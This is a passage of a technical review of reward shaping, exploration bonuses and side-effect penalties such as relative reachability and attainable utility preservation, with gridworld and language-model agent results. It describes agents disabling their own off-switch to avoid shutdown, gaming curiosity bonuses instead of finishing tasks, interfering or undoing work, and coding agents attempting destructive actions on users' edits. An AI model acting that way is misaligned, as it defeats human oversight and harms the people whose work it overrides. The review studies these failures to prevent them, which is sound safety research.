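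None of this depends on the invariance theorem, since a policy that gets fewer than half the problems right is far from any optimum. A second theorem in the paper is closer to what the experiments measure. It gives a lower bound on the improvement from one small update. The bound grows with how strongly the score separates responses and how well it agrees with the policy's existing advantages. This agreement can be negative, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the score does not conflict too much with the task. The benchmark results suggest that this condition was met.

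### A learned score with the terminal condition

A learned score can also serve as a true potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, do this for simulated robot arms that get a reward of 1 for completing a task and nothing before that. A small model that handles both images and text compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these choices, and the potential is

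- 0 if the state is terminal
- 0.9 · sigmoid(score) otherwise

This formula resembles the thinking reward, but the score no longer counts once the run is over. The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the goal's reward, so finishing always earns at least 0.1. Wrong labels can slow the robot's learning but can't change which policy is best, so Müller and Kudenko can use a small model to produce them. They report faster learning on two sets of robot tasks.

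They also avoid the earlier problem with stored experience. The potential changes as the network learns, so the program recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored moves after each update. However, the paper's definition of the potential includes the terminal condition, while its pseudocode just uses the network's output, so a programmer who worked from the pseudocode alone would leave the condition out.

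The robots can benefit from such a potential because they receive a reward on every move, so a bonus can affect learning before the final move cancels it. But GRPO, as Zhang and colleagues use it, learns only from the total reward for each response.

### Curiosity bonuses

When rewards are rare, designers often give an agent a bonus for exploring. A simple curiosity bonus is α/n for the n-th visit to a state within a run. Another method, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar states. These bonuses depend on the agent's history, so no potential that depends only on the current state can produce them. They can also distract the agent from its task. In one well-known experiment, an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations stayed in front of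 a screen showing random images.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses into a neutral form. Its method, PBIM, described in the first section, subtracts the accumulated bonus on the last step, scaled up to undo the discounting. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent gets bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps of a three-step run. The bonus on the last step is then −(1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9), or about −1.79, and the discounted bonuses sum to 1 + 0.45 − 0.81 × 1.79 = 0.

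The connection with shaping is that any bonus is already a difference of potentials. Let U_t be the discounted total of the bonuses from step t to the end of the run. Then

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

which is a shaping reward with potential −U_t. Here a terminal potential of zero is not enough. No bonuses remain at the end, so the potential there is already zero, but the potential at the start is −U₀, which depends on what the agent goes on to do. PBIM makes the total zero by choosing a terminal potential of −U₀/γᴺ. More generally, Forbes and colleagues prove that a shaping reward preserves the optimal policies if, at every step t, the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t does not depend on the action at that step. Grześ's condition is the special case in which Φ_N is zero and the action has no influence on Φ_t.

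PBIM meets this condition throughout the run. After the first step in the example, the agent has received 1, and its remaining bonuses will be worth −1/0.9 whatever it does. Later bonuses will also cancel anything more it collects.

The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on actions the agent takes later, and that every run ends. Most curiosity bonuses satisfy the first assumption, but "empowerment", which rewards states according to how strongly the agent's actions there can influence the future, does not. Every run must end because, in the one-exit room without a time limit, an agent that never leaves would keep all its bonuses.

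### Results with a key and a door

The first test was DoorKey, a puzzle on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and a run stops after 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits to a position, counted separately with and without the key.

A bonus that is not paid back when the episode ends can make the agent delay reaching the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, an agent next to the goal loses 0.005 by waiting one step. If the bonus coefficient α is 0.025, the bonus for waiting is larger than that loss until the agent has been on its square four times. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, an agent next to the goal loses 0.01 by waiting and gets a bonus of at most 0.0025, so it has no incentive to wait.

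In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) extended the method to subtract each bonus, divided by γᴰ, after a chosen delay of D steps, or at the end of the run if that comes first. Their general family, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), includes any schedule that subtracts each bonus exactly once and never before it is given. They prove that GRM covers every optimality-preserving reward of the form γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t, with potentials that may depend on the agent's history. With D = 0 there is no bonus, and with a very long delay GRM becomes PBIM.

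This table shows results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the setting where the plain bonus most often changes the best action. "Centred" means that the program first subtracts the average bonus.

| Bonus | Training steps until convergence | Steps to the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | – |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Did not converge | – |
| Repaid at the end, centred | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
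| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centred | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The plain bonus made agents take about 25 steps more than necessary. Repaying it at the end, with centring, removed less than half of this delay, although under the theorem the best policy is the same as without a bonus. The theorem does not cover how close an agent will get to that policy in ten million training steps. Each row also appears to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the puzzle, so small differences between rows mean little.

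In the mildest setting, with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the plain bonus did little harm. Agents trained with it converged after 1.46 million steps, compared with 1.67 million for agents with centred repayment at the end and 2.95 million for agents with no bonus. All three groups took 35 to 38 steps to reach the goal.

A bonus can also work well in this puzzle without a guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a procedure in which a language model writes the reward code and revises it after short training runs. One rule triggers a warning to the model when the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of runs succeed, which suggests that the agent may be collecting bonuses instead of finishing. With up to three revisions, the success rate on the same 8 × 8 puzzle was 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without any bonus. It is less clear that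 the revisions caused this improvement, because when the first prompt already contained full instructions and the same general warnings, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revising.

### Results on the cliff

In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff. Falling gives a reward of −100, reaching the goal gives 100, and every other move gives −1. The task is easy enough to solve without a bonus, so it tests whether a conversion can stop an unhelpful bonus from doing damage. In the first paper, agents with plain RND or uncentred repayment never reached the goal, while agents with centred repayment did as well as those with no bonus.

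The second paper repeated the experiment with more training and reduced random moves much faster, and the contrast was smaller. Plain RND was still the slowest, taking about 4,000 runs to reach rewards similar to the others', while the agent without a bonus needed about 500. But all the agents learned to reach the goal and differed mainly in how direct their routes were. Only the agents with no bonus and those whose bonuses were paid back after one step consistently took the shortest route, which was 13 moves.

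The two papers also report different results on a longer grid, 50 squares wide. In the first, no agent learned a stable route, though agents with centred repayment earned significantly more than those with no bonus. In the second, the agents averaged within about a step of the best route, and the agent without a bonus was among the best. Both papers list the same training settings for this grid. The evidence that repaid bonuses speed up learning therefore comes mostly from DoorKey.

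### What late repayment costs

Forbes and colleagues present the delay between a bonus and the penalty that cancels it as an advantage. Once an agent has learned that every bonus is later cancelled, the bonus no longer guides it. A later penalty takes longer to discover, so the agent keeps exploring for longer. In an easy task, the agent may discover the penalty before it has solved the task. This is how they explain why the agent with the plain bonus converged faster in the mildest DoorKey setting.

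If bonuses are usually positive, repaying them at the end also means that every run finishes with a large penalty, so the agent wrongly learns to avoid the places where runs tend to end, such as the goal. Centring reduces this effect because the adjusted bonuses and their repayments average zero. The DoorKey results fit this explanation. Without centring, agents with repayment at the end converged only in the mildest setting, where they took 2.29 million steps, compared with 1.67 million with centring.

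Taking the bonus back after one step causes a different bias. Where the bonus stays at about F, the agent receives F − F/γ on each step, which is slightly negative. This slightly penalizes the agent for lingering in unfamiliar places, just as ordinary shaping penalizes it for standing still in a state with a high potential.

In long runs, the scaling becomes the main problem. Runs of Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game from the first section, can last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99 for the bonus, a bonus from the first step grows by a factor of about 10¹⁹ before it is subtracted at the end. Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of this size in their 2025 experiments. The agents almost immediately converged on standing still as the best action and stopped exploring. Shorter delays worked better, but even the best, a delay of one step, scored significantly less than the plain bonus.

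### Correcting only the bonuses that matter

A short delay avoids the explosion, but whatever the delay, repayment discards the information in a bonus, even a harmless one. For example, a bonus that duplicates the task reward doubles every return, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. PBIM and GRM would still make the total of this bonus independent of the agent's actions.

ADOPS, the action-dependent method from the first section, avoids this by dropping repayment. It needs separate estimates of the task's values, V and Q, and of the bonus's value V_F, all under the agent's current policy. For each action, it calculates

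L = V(s) − Q(s,a) + V_F(s) − γV_F(s′)

L is the bonus at which the action would be exactly as good as the policy's average, counting both task reward and bonuses. If the action is worse than average on task reward alone, the agent gets its bonus or an amount just below L, whichever is smaller. Otherwise, it gets its bonus or L, whichever is larger.

In the room with two doors, suppose the policy is to leave by the front door, and only the side door has a curiosity bonus, of 4. For the side door, L is 5 − 3 = 2, so the method lowers the bonus to just under 2. This keeps the side door's total just below the front door's 5. The method would have left a bonus of 1 unchanged. Subtracting the bonus when the episode ends would have cancelled it whether it was 4 or 1, because leaving is the last step.

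The method works for runs that never end and for bonuses that depend on later actions. The proof assumes exact values and a learning algorithm that settles only on stable policies. A policy is unstable if changing its action in one state looks at least as good while the agent still follows the original policy, and strictly better once the agent has switched. An algorithm that tries small variations of its policy should move away from an unstable one.

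Exact values are the harder requirement to meet, particularly in a game where the agent may go a long time without scoring. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried a version that starts with the plain bonus and phases the correction in during training. As the first section mentioned, this version beat the plain bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. The difference was statistically significant over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). A version that also halved the bonus learned faster, which suggests that the usual bonus is too large for this game. The phased version offers no guarantee while the correction is partial. By the time the correction applies in full, the agent has explored much of the game with an uncorrected bonus, and its value estimates have had time to improve.

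## Side-effect penalties and the state they compare against

Unlike the exploration bonuses in the last section, a side-effect penalty is meant to change the optimal policy. Designers who reward a robot for carrying a box across a room rarely mention the vase in its path, and they couldn't list everything else it might damage. They can instead subtract from the reward a general measure of how much the agent has disturbed its surroundings. This measure has to compare the current state with a baseline state, and a poorly chosen baseline can give the agent an incentive to behave strangely.

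### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replace the task reward r on each step with

r − β d(s′; c)

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached, c is the comparison state, d measures the disturbance and β sets the weight of the penalty. Papers on this subject usually call c the "baseline", which is unrelated to the baselines in policy gradient methods. These papers use a penalty rather than an outright ban because some tasks need irreversible actions. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs, and a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for that.

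The most obvious choice for d is how hard it is to get back to c. This "unreachability" penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken an egg gets no further penalty for breaking vases.

Relative reachability considers every state instead of just one. Let reach(x,y) be the highest expected value of γ_r^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is

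d(s; c) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( reach(c,y) − reach(s,y), 0 )

The sum runs over all |S| states, so d is the average amount by which states are harder to reach from s than from c. States that are easier to reach from s add nothing to the sum. Each term is the difference between two values under an auxiliary reward that gives 1 for arriving at y, so this safety term is built from value functions.

Suppose a room contains two vases and γ_r is 1. All four states are reachable while both vases are intact. After the agent breaks one vase, only two are reachable, so d is 0.5 relative to the starting state. After it breaks both, d is 0.75. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases.

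With more vases, each one the agent breaks halves the number of reachable states. The first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. So the penalty is larger for a hundred broken vases than for one, but nearly all of it comes from the first few. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

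### Three states to compare against

The simplest comparison state is the agent's starting state. This works if only the agent changes the environment. The 2018 paper's counterexample is a sushi restaurant on a small grid, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, and it receives a penalty for that on each later step. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and her colleagues call **interference**. In their grid, interference requires no extra steps, so even a tiny β makes it worthwhile.

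A second option is the idle-run state, which is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had idled since the start. The person eats the sushi there too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this choice causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. In another grid, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the idle-run state, so rescuing it counts as a departure from that state. With discounting, relative reachability penalizes the rescue on every later step, because states with a broken vase are now a few steps further away. The agent can collect the 50 and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, without losing any task reward. This behavior is known in the papers as "offsetting".

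The last option, the idle-step state, is the state the environment would be in if the agent had idled for only the last step. It includes the results of all the agent's earlier actions. The agent gets one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, at the same moment as it gets the reward. After that, idling would leave the vase where it is, so putting it back would bring a second penalty instead of ending the first.

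However, an idle-step comparison misses delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had idled for the last step, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

The remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing, one starting from the actual state and one from the comparison state. It then compares reachability along both, weighting the states k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. The dropped vase breaks in only one of these futures, so the penalty applies at the step when the agent lets go.

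### Which penalties passed which test

Krakovna and her colleagues tried each combination on the sushi grid, the rescued vase and a third grid, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. Both routes make the starting state unreachable.

| Penalty | Comparison state | Sushi | Rescued vase | Box |
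|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability, discounted | Idle-run | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Idle-run | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability | Idle-step | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Idle-run | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Idle-run | Pass | Pass | Pass |
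| Relative reachability | Idle-step | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The unreachability penalty measured against the starting state passes the sushi test only because the agent can't get back to that state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. The undiscounted idle-run version of relative reachability passes only if it ignores states that have become easier to reach. A variant that penalizes both increases and decreases in reachability puts the vase back. Attainable utility preservation, a related penalty covered in the next section, did about as well as relative reachability.

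These results are weaker than the table suggests, because for each penalty and grid the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. A pass therefore means only that at least one of the eight values worked. A designer who had the hidden score could use it as the reward instead. The program also had a perfect model of what idling would lead to.

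### Ability at future tasks

Why do side effects matter at all? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, answer that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for being able to do future tasks:

β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Task i is to reach one particular state, F(i) is the probability of that task, and Vᵢ is its optimal value function. All states are treated as equally likely goals. D(s) is 1 if the run ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. This factor stops the agent from collecting the full value again at every step, which kept it in the room when the designer added Vᵢ(s′) to the reward. Staying in a state forever now earns that state's value once in total, the same as ending the run there.

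On its own, this reward gives the agent an incentive to interfere, because a dish that nobody has eaten is useful for more future tasks. The 2020 paper defines such an incentive as existing when, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more of the added reward than idling does. In the simplest example, the agent moves permanently from one state to a second if it idles, but another action keeps it in the first. With γ = 0.9, preventing the change earns more of the added reward than idling unless the second state is at least ten times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

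To remove this incentive, the method rewards the agent for each future task only to the extent that the agent could also have done it after idling. In a deterministic environment, this reward is the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(c), where c is the state the agent would have reached by idling. No policy can then receive more than Vᵢ(c), and idling receives that amount. Relative reachability penalizes the shortfall from Vᵢ(c), so the two methods create the same incentives here.

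With the corrected reward, the agent did not interfere with the sushi and caused no side effects in the box grid, a grid with a vase on the shortest path, or a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. Without the correction, it took the sushi. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start pushed the boxes into bad positions, because collecting a coin had already made a return impossible. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation could run on that puzzle, but the agent still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent without the added reward.

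### Should an agent undo what it has done?

The 2020 method returns to the idle-run state, which also brings back the incentive to undo. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the idle-step comparison to stop agents from undoing their work, according to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021). In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues replied that some undoing is desirable. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With idle-step comparisons and rollouts, the agent gets a penalty when it opens the door, because the vase would break if it then idled. It gets this penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, idling leads to a broken vase, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving it open.

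We can test both sides by putting the examples in the same house. An agent earns 5 for taking a vase off a belt in the yard, where it would otherwise fall and break. To reach the yard, the agent has to open a door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a lamp. A guest is also about to eat a sandwich. The agent has time to close the door, put the vase back or take the sandwich away before any of these things happen. The designer wants the vase and the lamp intact and the sandwich eaten.

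To isolate the effect of the comparison state c, we set the penalty to 1 per step for each object whose condition differs from its condition in c. For the idle-step state, we instead use rollouts and penalize each action once for every object whose eventual condition it changes.

| Comparison state | Vase | Lamp | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Saved | Intact | Taken from the guest |
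| Idle-run | Put back to break | Intact | Eaten |
| Idle-step, with rollouts | Saved | Broken | Eaten |

Each choice treats one object incorrectly. The idle-step version even penalizes closing the door, since that changes what happens to the lamp. If it counted only harm, closing the door would not be penalized, but the agent would still have no reason to close it.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing against the idle-run state and using the task reward to protect the task's result. The designer replaces the reward of 5 for the rescue with a reward of w on every step while the vase is intact. Keeping the vase then yields w − 1 per step, and putting it back yields nothing once it has broken, so the agent keeps it if w is above 1. The agent also closes the door and leaves the sandwich alone, so all three behaviours are right.

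Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this fix, and the house example illustrates the first two. First, a reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it accept other damage. If the only safe place for the vase is a shelf with a flowerpot on it, an agent with w above 2 will knock the pot off. The designer therefore has to choose w between 1 and 2, and in a real house nobody knows the corresponding numbers. Second, the rewards give the agent something to lose if someone switches it off. With w = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the remaining rewards, less penalties, are worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Third, many tasks have no finished state in which to give the reward, because it arrives bit by bit during the work.

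Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses avoids the problem with the original reward of 5. In a deterministic environment, no action can make an unreachable state reachable again, so the agent can prevent further losses but can't undo past ones. Closing the door is worthwhile because the lamp is still standing. Putting the vase back gains nothing, because an agent with an intact vase can still reach every state with a broken one. Taking the sandwich gains nothing either.

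But this version doesn't penalize reversible changes, so the agent could carry all the furniture into the yard and leave it there. The disagreement about undoing therefore concerns penalties that are also meant to discourage reversible changes. For those, Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent should leave alone the consequences of the goal, such as the saved vase, but may undo the consequences of the steps towards it, such as the open door. Telling the two apart requires a causal model of the environment, and their proposal covers only tasks with a definite goal state.

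### When idling is dangerous

Both comparisons with idling assume that doing nothing is a sensible default. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing leads to a crash when the agent is driving on a motorway. The 2018 paper describes a milder problem on a winding road, where idling at any moment would crash the car. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the spill is no loss compared with a crash. The idle-run state has the same fault if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

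For Krakovna and colleagues, the comparison state represents what happens by default, and the agent is not to blame for bad outcomes there. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy instead. The first view suits the sushi restaurant, where the agent is a bystander, but it is hard to defend for a driver, who is responsible for what happens when nobody steers. However, a safe driving policy has to come from someone who knows how to drive, so the designer must again describe good behaviour, which the penalty would otherwise make unnecessary.

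Rollouts have the same problem. If an agent jumps and the rollout then simulates it idling in mid-air, the simulated agent can't land properly, so the program may penalize a safe jump as a fall. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

Random events cause a separate difficulty. Suppose a person who walks through the room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not intervene in those cases and should avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. It therefore has to know what would have happened on this occasion, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to learn that outside a simulator. In a chaotic environment, almost any movement eventually changes the weather, so a penalty on all differences would either stop the agent from acting or be too weak to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities of outcomes instead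 of single histories.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Such measures have been hard to scale beyond small gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) attributes this largely to the need to observe the whole state, which is impossible for an agent that works on the open internet. Recent work on language models with access to email, files and databases mostly uses other methods, but the old problems recur.

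*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the comparison state with a list of permitted changes. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks, and any successful change outside the list counts as a side effect, apart from minor bookkeeping. For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email, and the model also comments on a linked support ticket. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs had a side effect, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that met the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. Many of these side effects came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before changing anything. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs had side effects.

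The list doesn't depend on what would have happened without the agent, so it creates no incentive to interfere or to put things back. But whoever writes each task has to decide in advance whether the agent may close the door. Training on the list could also give a model an incentive to always ask for clarification, because a model that does so never makes an unauthorized change. The researchers therefore also measure unnecessary questions. When they instructed three models to confirm changes first, side effects fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals met also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points.

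More capable models don't necessarily have fewer side effects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Interference occurs in practice when a person edits files that a coding agent is working on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. When training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This targets the fault of the starting-state comparison with a reward for avoiding one known kind of interference instead of a general penalty.

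Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, show why restoring the starting state is a poor test of whether an agent has cleaned up after itself. They had a program undo an agent's edit to a file after someone else had also changed it. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created restored the starting state, but could also delete a row that someone had since added. A penalty for differing from the starting state would be zero for both the restored file and the restored database.

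Some developers block irreversible actions instead of penalizing them. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks each proposed action against a handwritten list of ways to reverse it, and refuses the action if none is good enough. On airline customer-service tasks, this raised the average scores of four out of six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three kinds of task, however, scores rose for only 8 of 18 model-task pairs. On retail tasks, the score of the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The omelette problem may explain this, since a ban also blocks irreversible actions that the customer asked for, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The scores also don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

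## Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach each state. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) extends this from reaching states to pursuing any goal. It penalizes an action by how much it changes the reward the agent could collect if it switched to some other goal. A factory robot that spills paint becomes worse at every goal that needs a clean floor, so AUP penalizes the spill without the designer having to know which of those goals matters.

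### One step of the calculation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer choose a set of auxiliary rewards Rᵢ. The agent learns the optimal Q-function Qᵢ of each one. The task reward R(s,a) then becomes

R(s,a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅)

The numerator compares acting with idling for one step, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The denominator is the scale term, which requires positive auxiliary rewards.

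Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, with Q-values of 10 and 6 for idling. Walking into a vase leaves the first at 10 but lowers the second to 2. The absolute changes sum to 0 + 4 = 4 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 4/16, or about 0.17. Stepping around the vase, with Q-values of 9.9 and 6.1, has a penalty of 0.67 × 0.2/16, or about 0.008.

Because of the scale term, doubling every auxiliary reward doesn't change the penalty, but adding a constant to them does, since the constant cancels in the numerator and not in the denominator. The paper's alternative, dividing by the penalty for some mild action, avoids this.

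The scale term also limits how large λ can be. If finishing the task ends the run, the agent can collect no more auxiliary reward, so every Qᵢ(s,a) is zero. The numerator then equals the denominator and the penalty is exactly λ. An agent that earns 1 for finishing gets 1 − λ after the penalty, so it never finishes when λ is above 1.

### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five grids, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. Completing the task earned 1, and a hidden score deducted 2 for the side effect. The agents used 30 auxiliary rewards, each giving every state a random value between 0 and 1.

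Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and compared futures in which they idled after the current action (the rollouts from the last section). The "one-step" agent used the formula above without a model.

| Penalty | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, idle-step with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
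| AUP, one-step | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, idle-run | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, idle-run | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Surprisingly, random goals work, and five of them were enough on the box grid. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals are correlated, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. They also expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the idle-step comparison and penalized changes in both directions. The advantage in the table would then come from those two choices and not from the random goals.

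The one-step agent fails the off-switch test because Qᵢ(s,∅) assumes that the agent idles once and then does whatever is best for Rᵢ. The run ends unless the agent disables the switch within two steps, so doing what is best for Rᵢ includes disabling it on the second step. Disabling it now therefore has almost the same Q-value as idling. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per step while the agent is on, the penalty before scaling is at most 1. Comparing with actually being off would give a penalty of about 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the γ of 0.996 in these tests.

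### What the idle action adds to potential-based shaping

Without the scale term and the absolute value, most of the AUP penalty would cancel out. If Rᵢ depends only on the current state, then Qᵢ(s,a) = Rᵢ(s) + γE[Vᵢ(s′)], where Vᵢ is the optimal value function of Rᵢ. Subtracting Qᵢ(s,∅), and both adding and subtracting Vᵢ(s), gives

Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅) = E[γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)] + [Rᵢ(s) + Vᵢ(s) − Qᵢ(s,∅)]

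The first bracket is a shaping reward with potential Vᵢ, so it does not change the best policy if the agent uses the same discount factor for the task and for Rᵢ. The second bracket depends only on the current state. It is the auxiliary reward in that state plus Vᵢ(s) − Qᵢ(s,∅), the auxiliary value the agent would lose by idling for one step.

Adding the signed difference to the task reward therefore gives the agent a reason to spend time in states where idling loses value under Rᵢ, and subtracting it gives a reason to avoid them. If idling leaves the state unchanged, the second bracket simplifies to (1 − γ)Vᵢ(s), which is the amount the future-task method from the last section adds to the reward on each step before the run ends.

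For example, suppose an agent in a hall can enter room A or room B. It can leave the building from A for a task reward of 5 or from B for 4, and leaving ends the run. Each room also has a door to a storeroom. The only auxiliary reward is 10 for being in the storeroom, where the run also ends. The storeroom door in room A stays open, but the one in room B locks permanently if the agent idles for one step.

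With γ = 0.9, Vᵢ is 9 in both rooms. One step of idling lowers the auxiliary return by 0.9 in room A, because it delays the reward, and by 9 in room B. The table gives returns for λ = 0.2 without the scale term.

| Change to the task reward | Leave through A | Leave through B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Add λ times the signed difference | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Subtract λ times the signed difference | 5.8 | 3.4 |
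| Subtract λ times the absolute difference | 2.9 | 3.4 |

Adding the signed difference makes room B best, and subtracting it increases room A's advantage. Neither result comes from protecting the storeroom, which the agent gives up whichever route it takes.

With absolute values, gains no longer offset losses. Entering either room improves the agent's access to the storeroom, for a difference of 0.81. Leaving from A loses that access, for a difference of −8.1, or −7.29 after discounting. The signed total is −6.48, and the absolute total is 8.1. A gain on one auxiliary goal also can't offset a loss on another, so an agent can't make up for a broken vase by becoming better at something else.

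Leaving from B has no penalty, because the agent would lose the storeroom even if it idled there. The absolute penalty therefore also favours room B, although the agent loses just as much there. An agent can lower its penalty by going to a place where doing nothing is already destructive.

Dividing by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅) prevents the potentials from cancelling even without the absolute value, because a state's potential is divided by one number when the agent enters the state and by another when it leaves.

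### Losses, gains and the off-switch

Turner and colleagues penalise increases in what an agent could achieve, as well as decreases, because of the off-switch. If idling leads to shutdown, all the auxiliary values after idling are zero, and an agent that avoids shutdown raises them. A penalty on decreases alone therefore would not penalise resisting shutdown. A penalty on the absolute change does, and it also penalises an agent that switches itself off when it would otherwise have stayed on.

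Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this on the same off-switch grid with the idle-run comparison. When relative reachability and AUP penalized only decreases, the agent disabled the switch at all eight penalty weights they tried. It did not disable the switch when either measure penalized any difference.

The result depends on the set-up. When the penalty used the starting state as its comparison, no version disabled the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that an AUP agent with the same comparison did disable it, but they used a fixed λ of 0.67 and report that the agent leaves the switch alone once λ exceeds 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights up to 300, which may explain the disagreement. They add that one-sided and absolute penalties no longer differ on another grid, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the run continues.

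Penalising gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an impact penalty would discourage a chemical plant's controller from capturing carbon dioxide while doing its job, even if it could do so for free. They also point out that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. If the penalty depends on the mass of waste, the controller will prefer a small amount of toxic waste to a larger amount of oxygen, whatever the value of λ. AUP can distinguish the two if the auxiliary rewards reflect what people care about, but then the designer must again specify those things.

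### A larger test

The first AUP paper used grids with dozens of states. For *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley built a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. It has billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread for a long time. They wrote that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

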